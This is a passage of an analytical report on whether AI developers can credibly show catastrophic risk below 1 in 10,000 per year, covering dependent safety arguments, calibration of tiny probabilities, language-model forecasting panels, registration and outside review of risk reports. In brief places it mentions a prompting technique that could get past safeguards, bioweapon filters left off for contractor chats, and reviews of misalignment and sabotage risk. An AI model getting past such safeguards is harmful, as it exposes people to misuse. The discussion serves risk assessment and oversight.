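Even a small chance of a shared flaw can prevent a developer from showing that risk is below 1 in 10,000. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one mistake defeats every argument, the total doubt can't fall below 1 in 1,000, however many arguments the developer adds. Under the worst-case rule, the resulting risk estimate is more than ten times the limit.

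*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models how much a second argument helps when the two share an assumption. In its idealized example, one argument relies on testing the software and the other on a mathematical check that the software matches its specification. A mistake in the specification would undermine the check, and might also mislead whoever decides whether each test result is correct. With one set of plausible beliefs, each argument alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. If the arguments were independent, using both would reduce the doubt to 0.0144, but in the model it falls only to 0.045.

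The second argument therefore removed almost two-thirds of the doubt. If every further argument did the same, a developer would need nine arguments to reduce the doubt from 0.12 to the 0.00009 that the worst-case rule allows. If the arguments were fully independent, it would need five. Later arguments would probably help less than the second did, because the developer would use the most obvious independent sources of evidence first.

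Good test results can even reduce confidence. Using a computer search, Littlewood and Wright found a set of beliefs under which almost 18,000 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the software from 99.6 to 66.8 percent. A perfect record might mean that the software is very reliable or that the tests can't detect failures. Littlewood and Wright don't say whether real experts would hold such beliefs, but AI tests have a similar ambiguity. If a model never succeeds at a test of dangerous abilities, either it lacks them or the testers have failed to bring them out.

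A developer's arguments about an AI model can easily share weaknesses. The developer might argue that the model can't help an attacker and, separately, that its safeguards would block one. A new prompting technique could both bring out abilities that the tests missed and get past the safeguards. A third argument, that laboratory materials are hard to obtain, is more independent because the technique wouldn't affect it. However, if the same panel supplied the numbers for all three arguments, its errors would affect all three.

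Dependence has the opposite effect on components that must all be true. If the seven parts of the cyber example tend to be true or false together, they are more likely to all be true than the product method suggests. In the extreme case, the whole argument is as reliable as its weakest part, and each component would need a probability of 99.99 percent instead of 99.9986 percent. That allows seven times as much doubt, but it is still far more confidence than judgment could support for a claim about monitoring or emergency procedures.

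### Weaker claims

A developer can also make its claim easier to defend by stating a probability. The top claim in the cyber case is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable risk, and the argument for it is meant to show that serious harm can't happen. Barrett and colleagues suggest claiming instead, for example, that the chance of more than a certain number of deaths is at most some percentage. Confidence in this weaker claim should be higher, because one possible route to harm doesn't refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to put the probability inside the claim when the aim is to establish one, so that the argument has to justify it explicitly.

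Under a numerical limit, a weaker claim needs more confidence, because the risk it allows uses up part of the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the yearly risk would be at most 1 percent if the claim was false. A claim of no risk then needs 99 percent confidence, while a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 20,000 needs about 99.5 percent. If experts are only 90 percent sure that the model could never help an attacker, the total risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is above the limit. If the same experts are 99.6 percent sure that the risk is at most 1 in 20,000, the total is at most about 1 in 11,000, which is below it. The weaker claim helps here because the experts' doubt falls from 10 percent to 0.4 percent, while the doubt the limit allows falls only from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. Under the full worst-case rule, the experts would need 99.995 percent confidence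 in the weaker claim, which is again out of reach.

Experts may not find the weaker claim easier to judge, either. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable saying that a very simple system might be perfect than that a complex one has faults but will almost never fail. An early model that knew almost nothing about viruses was like the simple system, and its developer could plausibly say that it was no help to an attacker. The developer of a model that matches specialists on laboratory questions has to argue that harm is possible but very unlikely, which is the hardest kind of claim to support.

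The replies work best in combination. Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of at most 1 in 100,000 and has two partly independent arguments, which together leave a 4.5 percent chance that the claim is false, as in Littlewood and Wright's example. The developer would meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 if the risk in that case was no more than about 1 in 500. Experts can think about 1 in 500 more easily than about 1 in 100,000, but they would have to justify it without relying on either of the arguments that had failed.

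## Testing whether experts' small probabilities can be trusted

Even a figure such as 1 in 500 has to come from someone whose small probabilities can be trusted. The natural check is to compare that person's earlier probabilities with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10 percent if about a tenth of the events they call 10 percent likely occur, but calibration is much harder to check at 1 in 10,000.

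### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an expert gives a 10 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If 10 percent is right, about 30 will happen, and the count will usually fall between 20 and 40. If the true chance is 20 percent, about 60 will happen, which will clearly show that the expert's estimate was too low.

Now suppose the expert gives 300 events a chance of 1 in 10,000 each. Probably none of them will happen, but none happening would also be the most likely result if the true chance were ten times higher. The table gives the chance that no event happens.

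| Questions | True chance is 1 in 10,000 | True chance is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 5% | Practically zero |

If an expert answers "1 in 10,000" to 3,000 questions and none of the events happens, that is fair evidence that the true rate is not ten times higher. But even an accurate expert has a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one event among those 3,000, and the regulator would then not know whether the estimates were accurate. By the same arithmetic as for years without a catastrophe, it takes about 30,000 questions without an event to bring the upper bound on the rate down to 1 in 10,000. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same relative precision that 300 questions give for a rate of 10 percent would take more than 300,000 questions. At five minutes a question, answering 30,000 would take one person 312 eight-hour days.

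A risk model avoids part of this problem because experts estimate probabilities of 5 to 20 percent, which a few hundred questions can test. The test could still miss small errors. If an expert gives 300 events a 10 percent chance each and the true chance is 13 percent, about 39 will happen instead of 30, and luck could explain the difference. If the true probability is 1.3 times the estimate at each of five steps, the product of the estimates is too low by a factor of $1.3^5\approx3.7$. The invented bioweapon estimate of 1 in 50,000 then becomes about 1 in 13,500, which still meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. So a calibration test at moderate probabilities would give some support to an estimate that is one-fifth of the limit, as long as the chain of steps is sound and the test questions resemble those steps.

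### Good averages can hide bad extremes

Some forecasts have excellent records. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about a million resolved contracts on four prediction platforms, found that the probabilities implied by market prices were highly calibrated. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, studied 1,141 markets that one platform ran over 12 years. When he grouped its forecasts into bands 5 percentage points wide, the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened was under 1 percentage point. But this result can't show whether forecasts of 1 in 10,000 are accurate, because 1 percentage point is a hundred times that probability and the lowest band also includes forecasts as high as 1 in 25.

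An average calibration error can hide large errors in small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts, and 990 of them are perfectly calibrated. The other ten are forecasts of 1 in 10,000, and one of those ten events happens. The average calibration error over all 1,000 forecasts is about 0.1 percentage points, which looks excellent, although events in the group of ten happened a thousand times as often as the forecaster predicted.

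The usual scoring rules barely register such mistakes either. If the true chance is 1 in 100 and the expert says 1 in 10,000, the expected Brier score (the squared error used in the geopolitical tournament) gets worse by

$$(0.01-0.0001)^2\approx0.0001.$$

Someone who answers 50 percent to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. A hundredfold error in small probabilities changes the score by much less than that, so it has almost no effect on a forecaster's ranking.

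A logarithmic score is more sensitive. It penalizes forecasters by $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Compared with giving the true probability, saying 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 100 adds about 0.036 to the average penalty per question, and the opposite mistake adds about 0.0095. It makes sense for a regulator to penalize false reassurance more heavily. But the penalty for false reassurance applies only when one of the unlikely events happens, and until then the expert who gave the lowest probabilities has the best score.

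Research on betting confirms that extreme probabilities need separate attention. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overrated horses that were unlikely to win. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds something similar on the betting platform Polymarket, where buyers of low-priced contracts lost 6.3 percent on average when the researchers gave every market equal weight. The result reversed when they instead gave every event equal weight, regardless of how many markets it had.

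Participants in the geopolitical tournament tended to err the other way. They were slightly overconfident, especially in their most confident forecasts, so events they considered very unlikely happened a little more often than they predicted. Le (2026) found in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, using 292 million trades on two platforms, that calibration also varies by subject and by how far ahead people are forecasting. A regulator therefore can't apply a correction from horse racing or elections to a panel on biological weapons.

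However, an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author of the study of precision in the geopolitical tournament, as saying that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities. His example of a difference that matters for policy was 5 percent versus 2 percent. This is encouraging for estimating one step of a risk model, but 2 percent is still 200 times the limit.

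### What test questions can show

Because nobody can wait for 30,000 outcomes, analysts usually test experts on questions from their own field whose answers are already known, as in the performance weighting described earlier. These tests can quickly reveal serious overconfidence. If an expert gives ten ranges and claims 90 percent confidence in each, about one range should miss the true value. A well-calibrated expert would have five or more misses in only about one in 600 such tests.

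An expert's results on test questions carry over to a catastrophe estimate only if the questions draw on the same knowledge. A virologist may know how often cell cultures fail but not how terrorist groups recruit. The expert's errors on ordinary probabilities also have to resemble their errors on very small ones, because ten questions about 90 percent ranges don't test a claim of 99.99 percent confidence. Finally, the expert has to answer both kinds of question equally candidly. That may be harder in a compliance case, where a product release depends on the estimate and the expert may know what the developer hopes to hear.

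Researchers could check these conditions only by comparing test scores with accuracy in predicting catastrophes, but they have no record of catastrophes to use. The closest they have come is comparing accuracy on short-term questions with beliefs about long-term risks.

### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts have fared

AI experts and forecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament included many short-term questions so that organizers could score participants within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

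Participants underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. The first three are about scores on standard tests for language models, and the last is about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
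| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same burst of progress in language models affected all four tests, so they aren't independent. Participants also didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

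Forecasters have continued to make errors about AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists this among the forecasts that underestimated AI progress. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere keep failing on AI, though some of the experts he spoke to doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem. Such errors are worrying for a compliance estimate because if a panel assumes that next year's models will be less capable than they turn out to be, every later step in its risk model will build on that mistake.

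Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the short-term questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" would also be right every time until the first catastrophe.

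The two groups had similar records, but their estimates fell on opposite sides of a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 0.35 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Spread over the roughly eight years that remained, these figures are about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 2,300 per year. Across the whole tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so choosing the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have shown a regulator which estimate to use.

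Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

Because some questions won't have answers for decades, the organizers also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters who did best at this put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.001 percent, a tenth of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. If people who understand others' views also understand the world better, this result supports the lower estimates. But superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many of them belong to a small community that has discussed forecasting for years. Members of a compliance panel scored this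 way would have a reason to converge on the answer they expect from one another.

Disagreement among experts limits how accurate they can be as a group, even when there are no outcomes to check their estimates against. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of those experts was wrong by a factor of 100,000 or more.

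### Odds and percentages

How a question is asked can change the answer more than any evidence does. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, their median answers were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

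| Question | Asked as a percentage | Asked as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 because of AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up asked for odds instead of a percentage and also added examples, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the difference. People asked for a percentage may think of 1 percent as the smallest sensible answer, and reading about lightning and presidents puts several much smaller numbers in their minds. Either way, it is hard to believe that most respondents had a definite probability in mind before the survey asked for one.

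In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee personally expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but a commenter replied that a millionfold effect could shrink a great deal and still be large. Even a far smaller effect would matter for compliance. If switching from percentages to odds lowered a panel's answers only tenfold, an estimate of 1 in 5,000 would become 1 in 50,000, and the developer would pass.

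The employee also said that the forecasting of low probabilities had been studied very little and that the institute had begun a project on it. In its later review of the tournament, the institute still listed methods for improving such forecasts as part of its future work.

In the meantime, a developer can test whether its own experts' answers depend on the response format. It could ask each expert for a percentage and, some weeks later, for odds, without any examples. An expert whose two answers differ by a factor of ten should explain which one they believe and why. The developer should also report which format it used. The format matters less for a step with a probability near 10 percent, because "10 percent" and "1 in 10" are equally familiar.

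### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Engineers have been estimating small probabilities for long enough that some of their estimates can be compared with events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* analyzed two American designs in detail and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The American count mentioned earlier, one core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years, is about five times the estimated rate. But even at the estimated rate, there was about a 17 percent chance of at least one accident in that time, so the count is weak evidence against the estimate.

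The 1975 estimate implies one core melt in the roughly 20,000 reactor-years that the world's power reactors have now run. Excluding smaller accidents in early designs, five cores have melted or been destroyed: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. Whether this refutes the estimate depends on what counts as an event.

| Method of counting | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
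|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor separately | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 25% |

There are reasons for each way of counting. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design quite unlike the two the study examined. Depending on the count, accidents happened two to five times as often as the study estimated, and the lowest of these rates could easily be due to bad luck. Half a century of operation is enough to show that the estimate wasn't wildly wrong, but not enough to show whether it was accurate.

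The Space Shuttle had a much worse record. Challenger broke up in 1986, on the program's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the vehicle and crew.

| Source | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA's later analysis, earliest flights | About 1 in 10 |
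| NASA's later analysis, last flights | About 1 in 90 |
| Outcome, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about 1 in a million. Under the engineers' estimate, it would have been 39 percent. Two losses are too few to determine the average risk precisely, since anything from about 0.2 to 5 percent per flight would fit, but they are enough to rule out the managers' estimate.

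The engineers had an advantage partly because they could count past failures. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. He allowed for improvements since the early failures and thought that 1 in 100 might be achievable with special care. According to Feynman, NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A developer facing a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 could make the same mistake and treat the limit as an estimate of its model's actual risk.

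Before the accident, the flight record couldn't have shown whether the managers' or the engineers' estimate was better. The first 24 flights all came back, which was almost certain if the managers were right and had a 79 percent chance if the engineers were. The later NASA analysis put the risk at 1 in 10 per flight, which would have made 24 safe returns only about 8 percent likely, but that analysis had the benefit of hindsight, including two accidents.

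The Shuttle case shows that people with full access to a system, and every reason to want it to be safe, can misjudge its risk by a factor of more than a thousand. The managers' estimate is famous because it was so wrong, so it doesn't show how often official estimates fail.

### Language models as experts

A language model could answer 30,000 test questions without getting tired, which removes one obstacle to checking small probabilities, and it would cost less than a human panel. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. In their version, language models act as both the panel of five specialists and the organizer who summarizes the answers between rounds.

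Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels' accuracy on three sets of hacking tasks for which other researchers had already measured various AI agents' success rates. They hid one result at a time, showed a panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. Panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The panels also responded sensibly to evidence, but they lost their accuracy when the researchers concealed the names of the agents and tasks.

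An error of 5 percentage points is tolerable for a step with a probability of 40 percent, but it is 500 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. The simulated specialists also misjudged their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the tasks. On one set of tasks, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Developers will often create the same situation when they ask a simulated panel about their newest and most capable model.

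Lorenz and Fritz also repeated two SaferAI studies with simulated panels. On the malware questions, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers differed from those of one human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for quantities such as the number of attackers. SaferAI's own simulated experts had the same weakness.

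One disagreement between the simulated and human panels, about ransom payments, came from a misreading of the question. The question gave both the share of victims who pay and the average payment, and four of the five specialists on each simulated panel started from the wrong quantity. The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, the answers moved close to the human ones. Few human panels leave such a complete record of their reasoning or can be rerun from scratch. But the episode also shows how easily simulated experts can make the same mistake.

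The five specialists on a panel are one model given five descriptions. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different specialists on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and estimates from the same specialist on different models differed by 4.8. After the specialists saw a summary of that round, the average difference between specialists fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Close agreement on such a panel is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty.

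Wording may matter for language models too. *Hearsay or Fact* (2026) describes an experiment that gives models the same information either as a fact or as something someone said, and asks for either one probability or five weighted ones. A developer could run a similar check on a simulated panel in an afternoon and include the comparison of odds with percentages.

In July 2026, AI forecasters reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of skill on ordinary forecasting questions. Parity here means that the difference was too small to detect statistically (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he changed his mind. But a ranking on such questions is an average, and like any other average it is insensitive to errors in very small probabilities.

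AI models have been weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these about a year ago, and that experts still consider them behind top superforecasters. Risk models consist mostly of such questions, since each step assumes the earlier ones succeeded.

The institute is also testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position as often as they like. The tests are meant to study forecasts of cause and effect, but researchers could also use replays to check small probabilities. If they played on from one position 30,000 times, they could see whether an event that a model had given a 1 in 10,000 chance happened about that often. Skill at forecasting a game with fixed rules may not carry over to forecasting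 bioterrorism.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard cited earlier, uses language models to forecast catastrophes. It runs every week, and each model does its own research on the web. In September 2026, the median of its four models' estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6 percent, compared with 2 percent for the institute's human experts. Individual models ranged from 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

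The dashboard also includes forecasts that the models made on the assumption that AI progress over the next six months would be faster than they expected. Each model assumed a level of progress that it had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 were then 1.42 times as high. If the models underestimate AI progress as other forecasters have, their own reasoning implies that their ordinary forecasts are probably too low.

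Running the dashboard every week makes its answers easy to compare over time but adds little evidence about whether they are right. In a year it will produce 52 forecasts of a catastrophe within 12 months, each covering almost the same period as the one before. If no catastrophe happens, that is closer to one successful forecast than to 52. The models may also agree partly because they learned from much of the same text and can find the same published estimates online.

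Repeatable answers let an inspector rerun the questions and confirm that a developer has reported the result honestly. They also make it easy for the developer to try fifty wordings and submit the one with the lowest estimate, so the developer should specify the questions and the model in the plan it files in advance. All four models on the dashboard at its launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems a risk threshold would cover. A regulator should be especially wary of a developer that uses its own model as the expert, because the way it trained the model could affect the model's estimates of the developer's risks.

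## What to require besides the estimate

A developer can get a low estimate from a single expert panel without lying, through choices that might each be defensible. The developer has to decide whom to ask, which scenarios to model, which baseline to use, how to word the questions and how to average the answers. Suppose a neutral team would put a model's yearly risk at 1 in 5,000. If each of the developer's five choices lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.6, it falls to about 1 in 52,000.

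Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may lead companies to produce artificially low estimates. Setting the limit in advance prevents a company from looking at its estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company more reason to lower the estimate, which is easy to do when the process is subjective.

This pressure may already affect quantities that are easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly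 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement may have been sincere. But an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty can't show that the true value is below 2.

### What each safeguard can catch

A regulator can take the choice of experts away from the developer. Suppose a field has 20 qualified experts, of whom 15 put the risk at 1 in 50,000 and five put it at 1 in 100. A developer who picks five of them for a panel can leave out all the worried ones. If an outside body draws the five at random, the panel will include at least one worried expert 81 percent of the time, and the mean will then exceed 1 in 10,000. In the other 19 percent of draws, the developer passes by luck. The outside body should therefore question all 20 experts if it can, or make sure the panel reflects the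 known spread of opinion.

An outside body may also be able to give the panel better information. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points. A panel assembled by the developer will probably see only the company's information. But if all 20 experts share a mistaken belief about what holds attackers back, having an outside body choose among them won't correct it.

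The developer should file its plan in advance on a register that also lists every panel it convenes. If each panel has a 20 percent chance of producing an estimate under the limit by luck, a developer that convenes five and reports only the lowest result has a 67 percent chance of passing.

There is some evidence from medicine that registration matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large American trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began registering such trials publicly, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration also can't improve a bad plan, so a risk model that leaves out a route to harm is just as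 incomplete if the developer files it early.

Publishing each expert's answers and reasons lets outsiders see where an expert misread a question or made a weak argument. In biology, some reasons may describe how to carry out an attack, so only the regulator should see those. Experts may also be less candid if a future employer can look up their answers, so the developer could publish the panel members' names and, separately, the answers without names.

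The same openness helps outsiders judge the evaluators. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a high-level verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good. If evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Koessler and colleagues also suggest breaking the risk into events and giving each to a different assessor. One person would estimate how much a model helps with the idea for a biological attack, another how much it helps with acquiring the agent, and so on through its release. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the total toward the limit. But nobody may notice when the same skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step. In the invented bioweapon example, that tendency raised the estimate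 63-fold. Each assessor would have to know exactly which earlier successes to assume, and someone independent of the developer would have to check that the steps fit together.

That leaves mistakes in the argument itself, which someone has to look for. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company challenge its safety case with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Their value depends on how many flaws they find. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the developer's argument has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

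$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9}\approx2.2\%.$$

The table combines this with the running estimate of 1 in 50,000 if the argument is sound and the earlier yearly risk of 1.2 percent if it is flawed.

| Reviews that find nothing | Chance of a serious flaw | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 820 |
| One | 2.2% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Two, independent | 0.44% | 1 in 14,000 |

On these assumptions, two clean reviews help the developer more than any refinement of its estimate, and the developer meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 only with both. The second review adds much less if both reviewers have the same training and overlook the same things.

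A regulator can roughly measure the 80 percent by planting errors in the documents, as SaferAI did when it gave a cybersecurity expert three falsified probabilities. Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants them already knows that they are errors. Reviewers who hope the developer will hire them again have a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should choose the reviewer and collect the fee from the developer. Paying reviewers a bonus for each serious flaw they find would reward persistence, but the regulator would have to decide which flaws are serious.

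### What outside reviewers examine now

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will soon have external auditors. They signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted.

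| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent committee of the board check compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) |

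The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of its five commitments mentions the probability of a catastrophe, so a company could keep all of them without anyone estimating it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors could still be useful if they check whether each company's controls work, but the companies themselves set the standards for those controls.

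METR's reviews of Anthropic give a better idea of what an outside body can do. METR published four in October and November 2026, on quite different terms.

| Subject | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the August risk report | The report alone | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Automated research section of the same report | A private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
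| How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by October | Internal metrics, unreleased models' test scores, staff interviews | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Access to the model and some company information | Could review and edit the summary |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and approved the final text after Anthropic edited it. Working unpaid removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything.

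Outside reviewers have found real weaknesses in developers' risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This is an important criticism of an expert elicitation, because everyone surveyed worked for the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different report, accepted the overall risk rating but found several of the supporting claims weak.

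These verdicts concern verbal ratings, however, and an auditor can't check a probability that the company hasn't stated. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of "low" for the catastrophic risk from its July models. Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" between February and August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

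An auditor given a number to check might still be unable to say much about its accuracy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators tried to measure how much faster the company's models were improving than they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that most of the team settled on about twice as fast, but that neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. They had eleven weeks, unusual access and company records containing evidence of the rate of improvement. Such records don't exist for the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so an auditor would mostly be checking the procedure and reasons behind the estimate.

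Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust because of the redactions. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers go faster. In *An update on independent evaluators (2026)*, it offers deep access for evaluators as a substitute for publishing everything, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

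Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should spend their time producing evidence. This suggests that a regulator applying a numerical threshold may learn more from a reviewer who tests the steps of a risk model than from one who checks the final figure.

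The August report contains a fact that matters more than a panel's opinion. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Contractors may be unlikely attackers, but a gap like this can undermine an estimate that assumes the filters are always on. In the earlier example, safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts and reduce the risk from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 50,000. If a tenth of the attempts came through a channel with no safeguards, the risk would be about 1 in 17,000. A reviewer with access to the company's systems could find the gap, but an expert panel would have no reason to suspect it.

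### What regulators do when nobody can show the number

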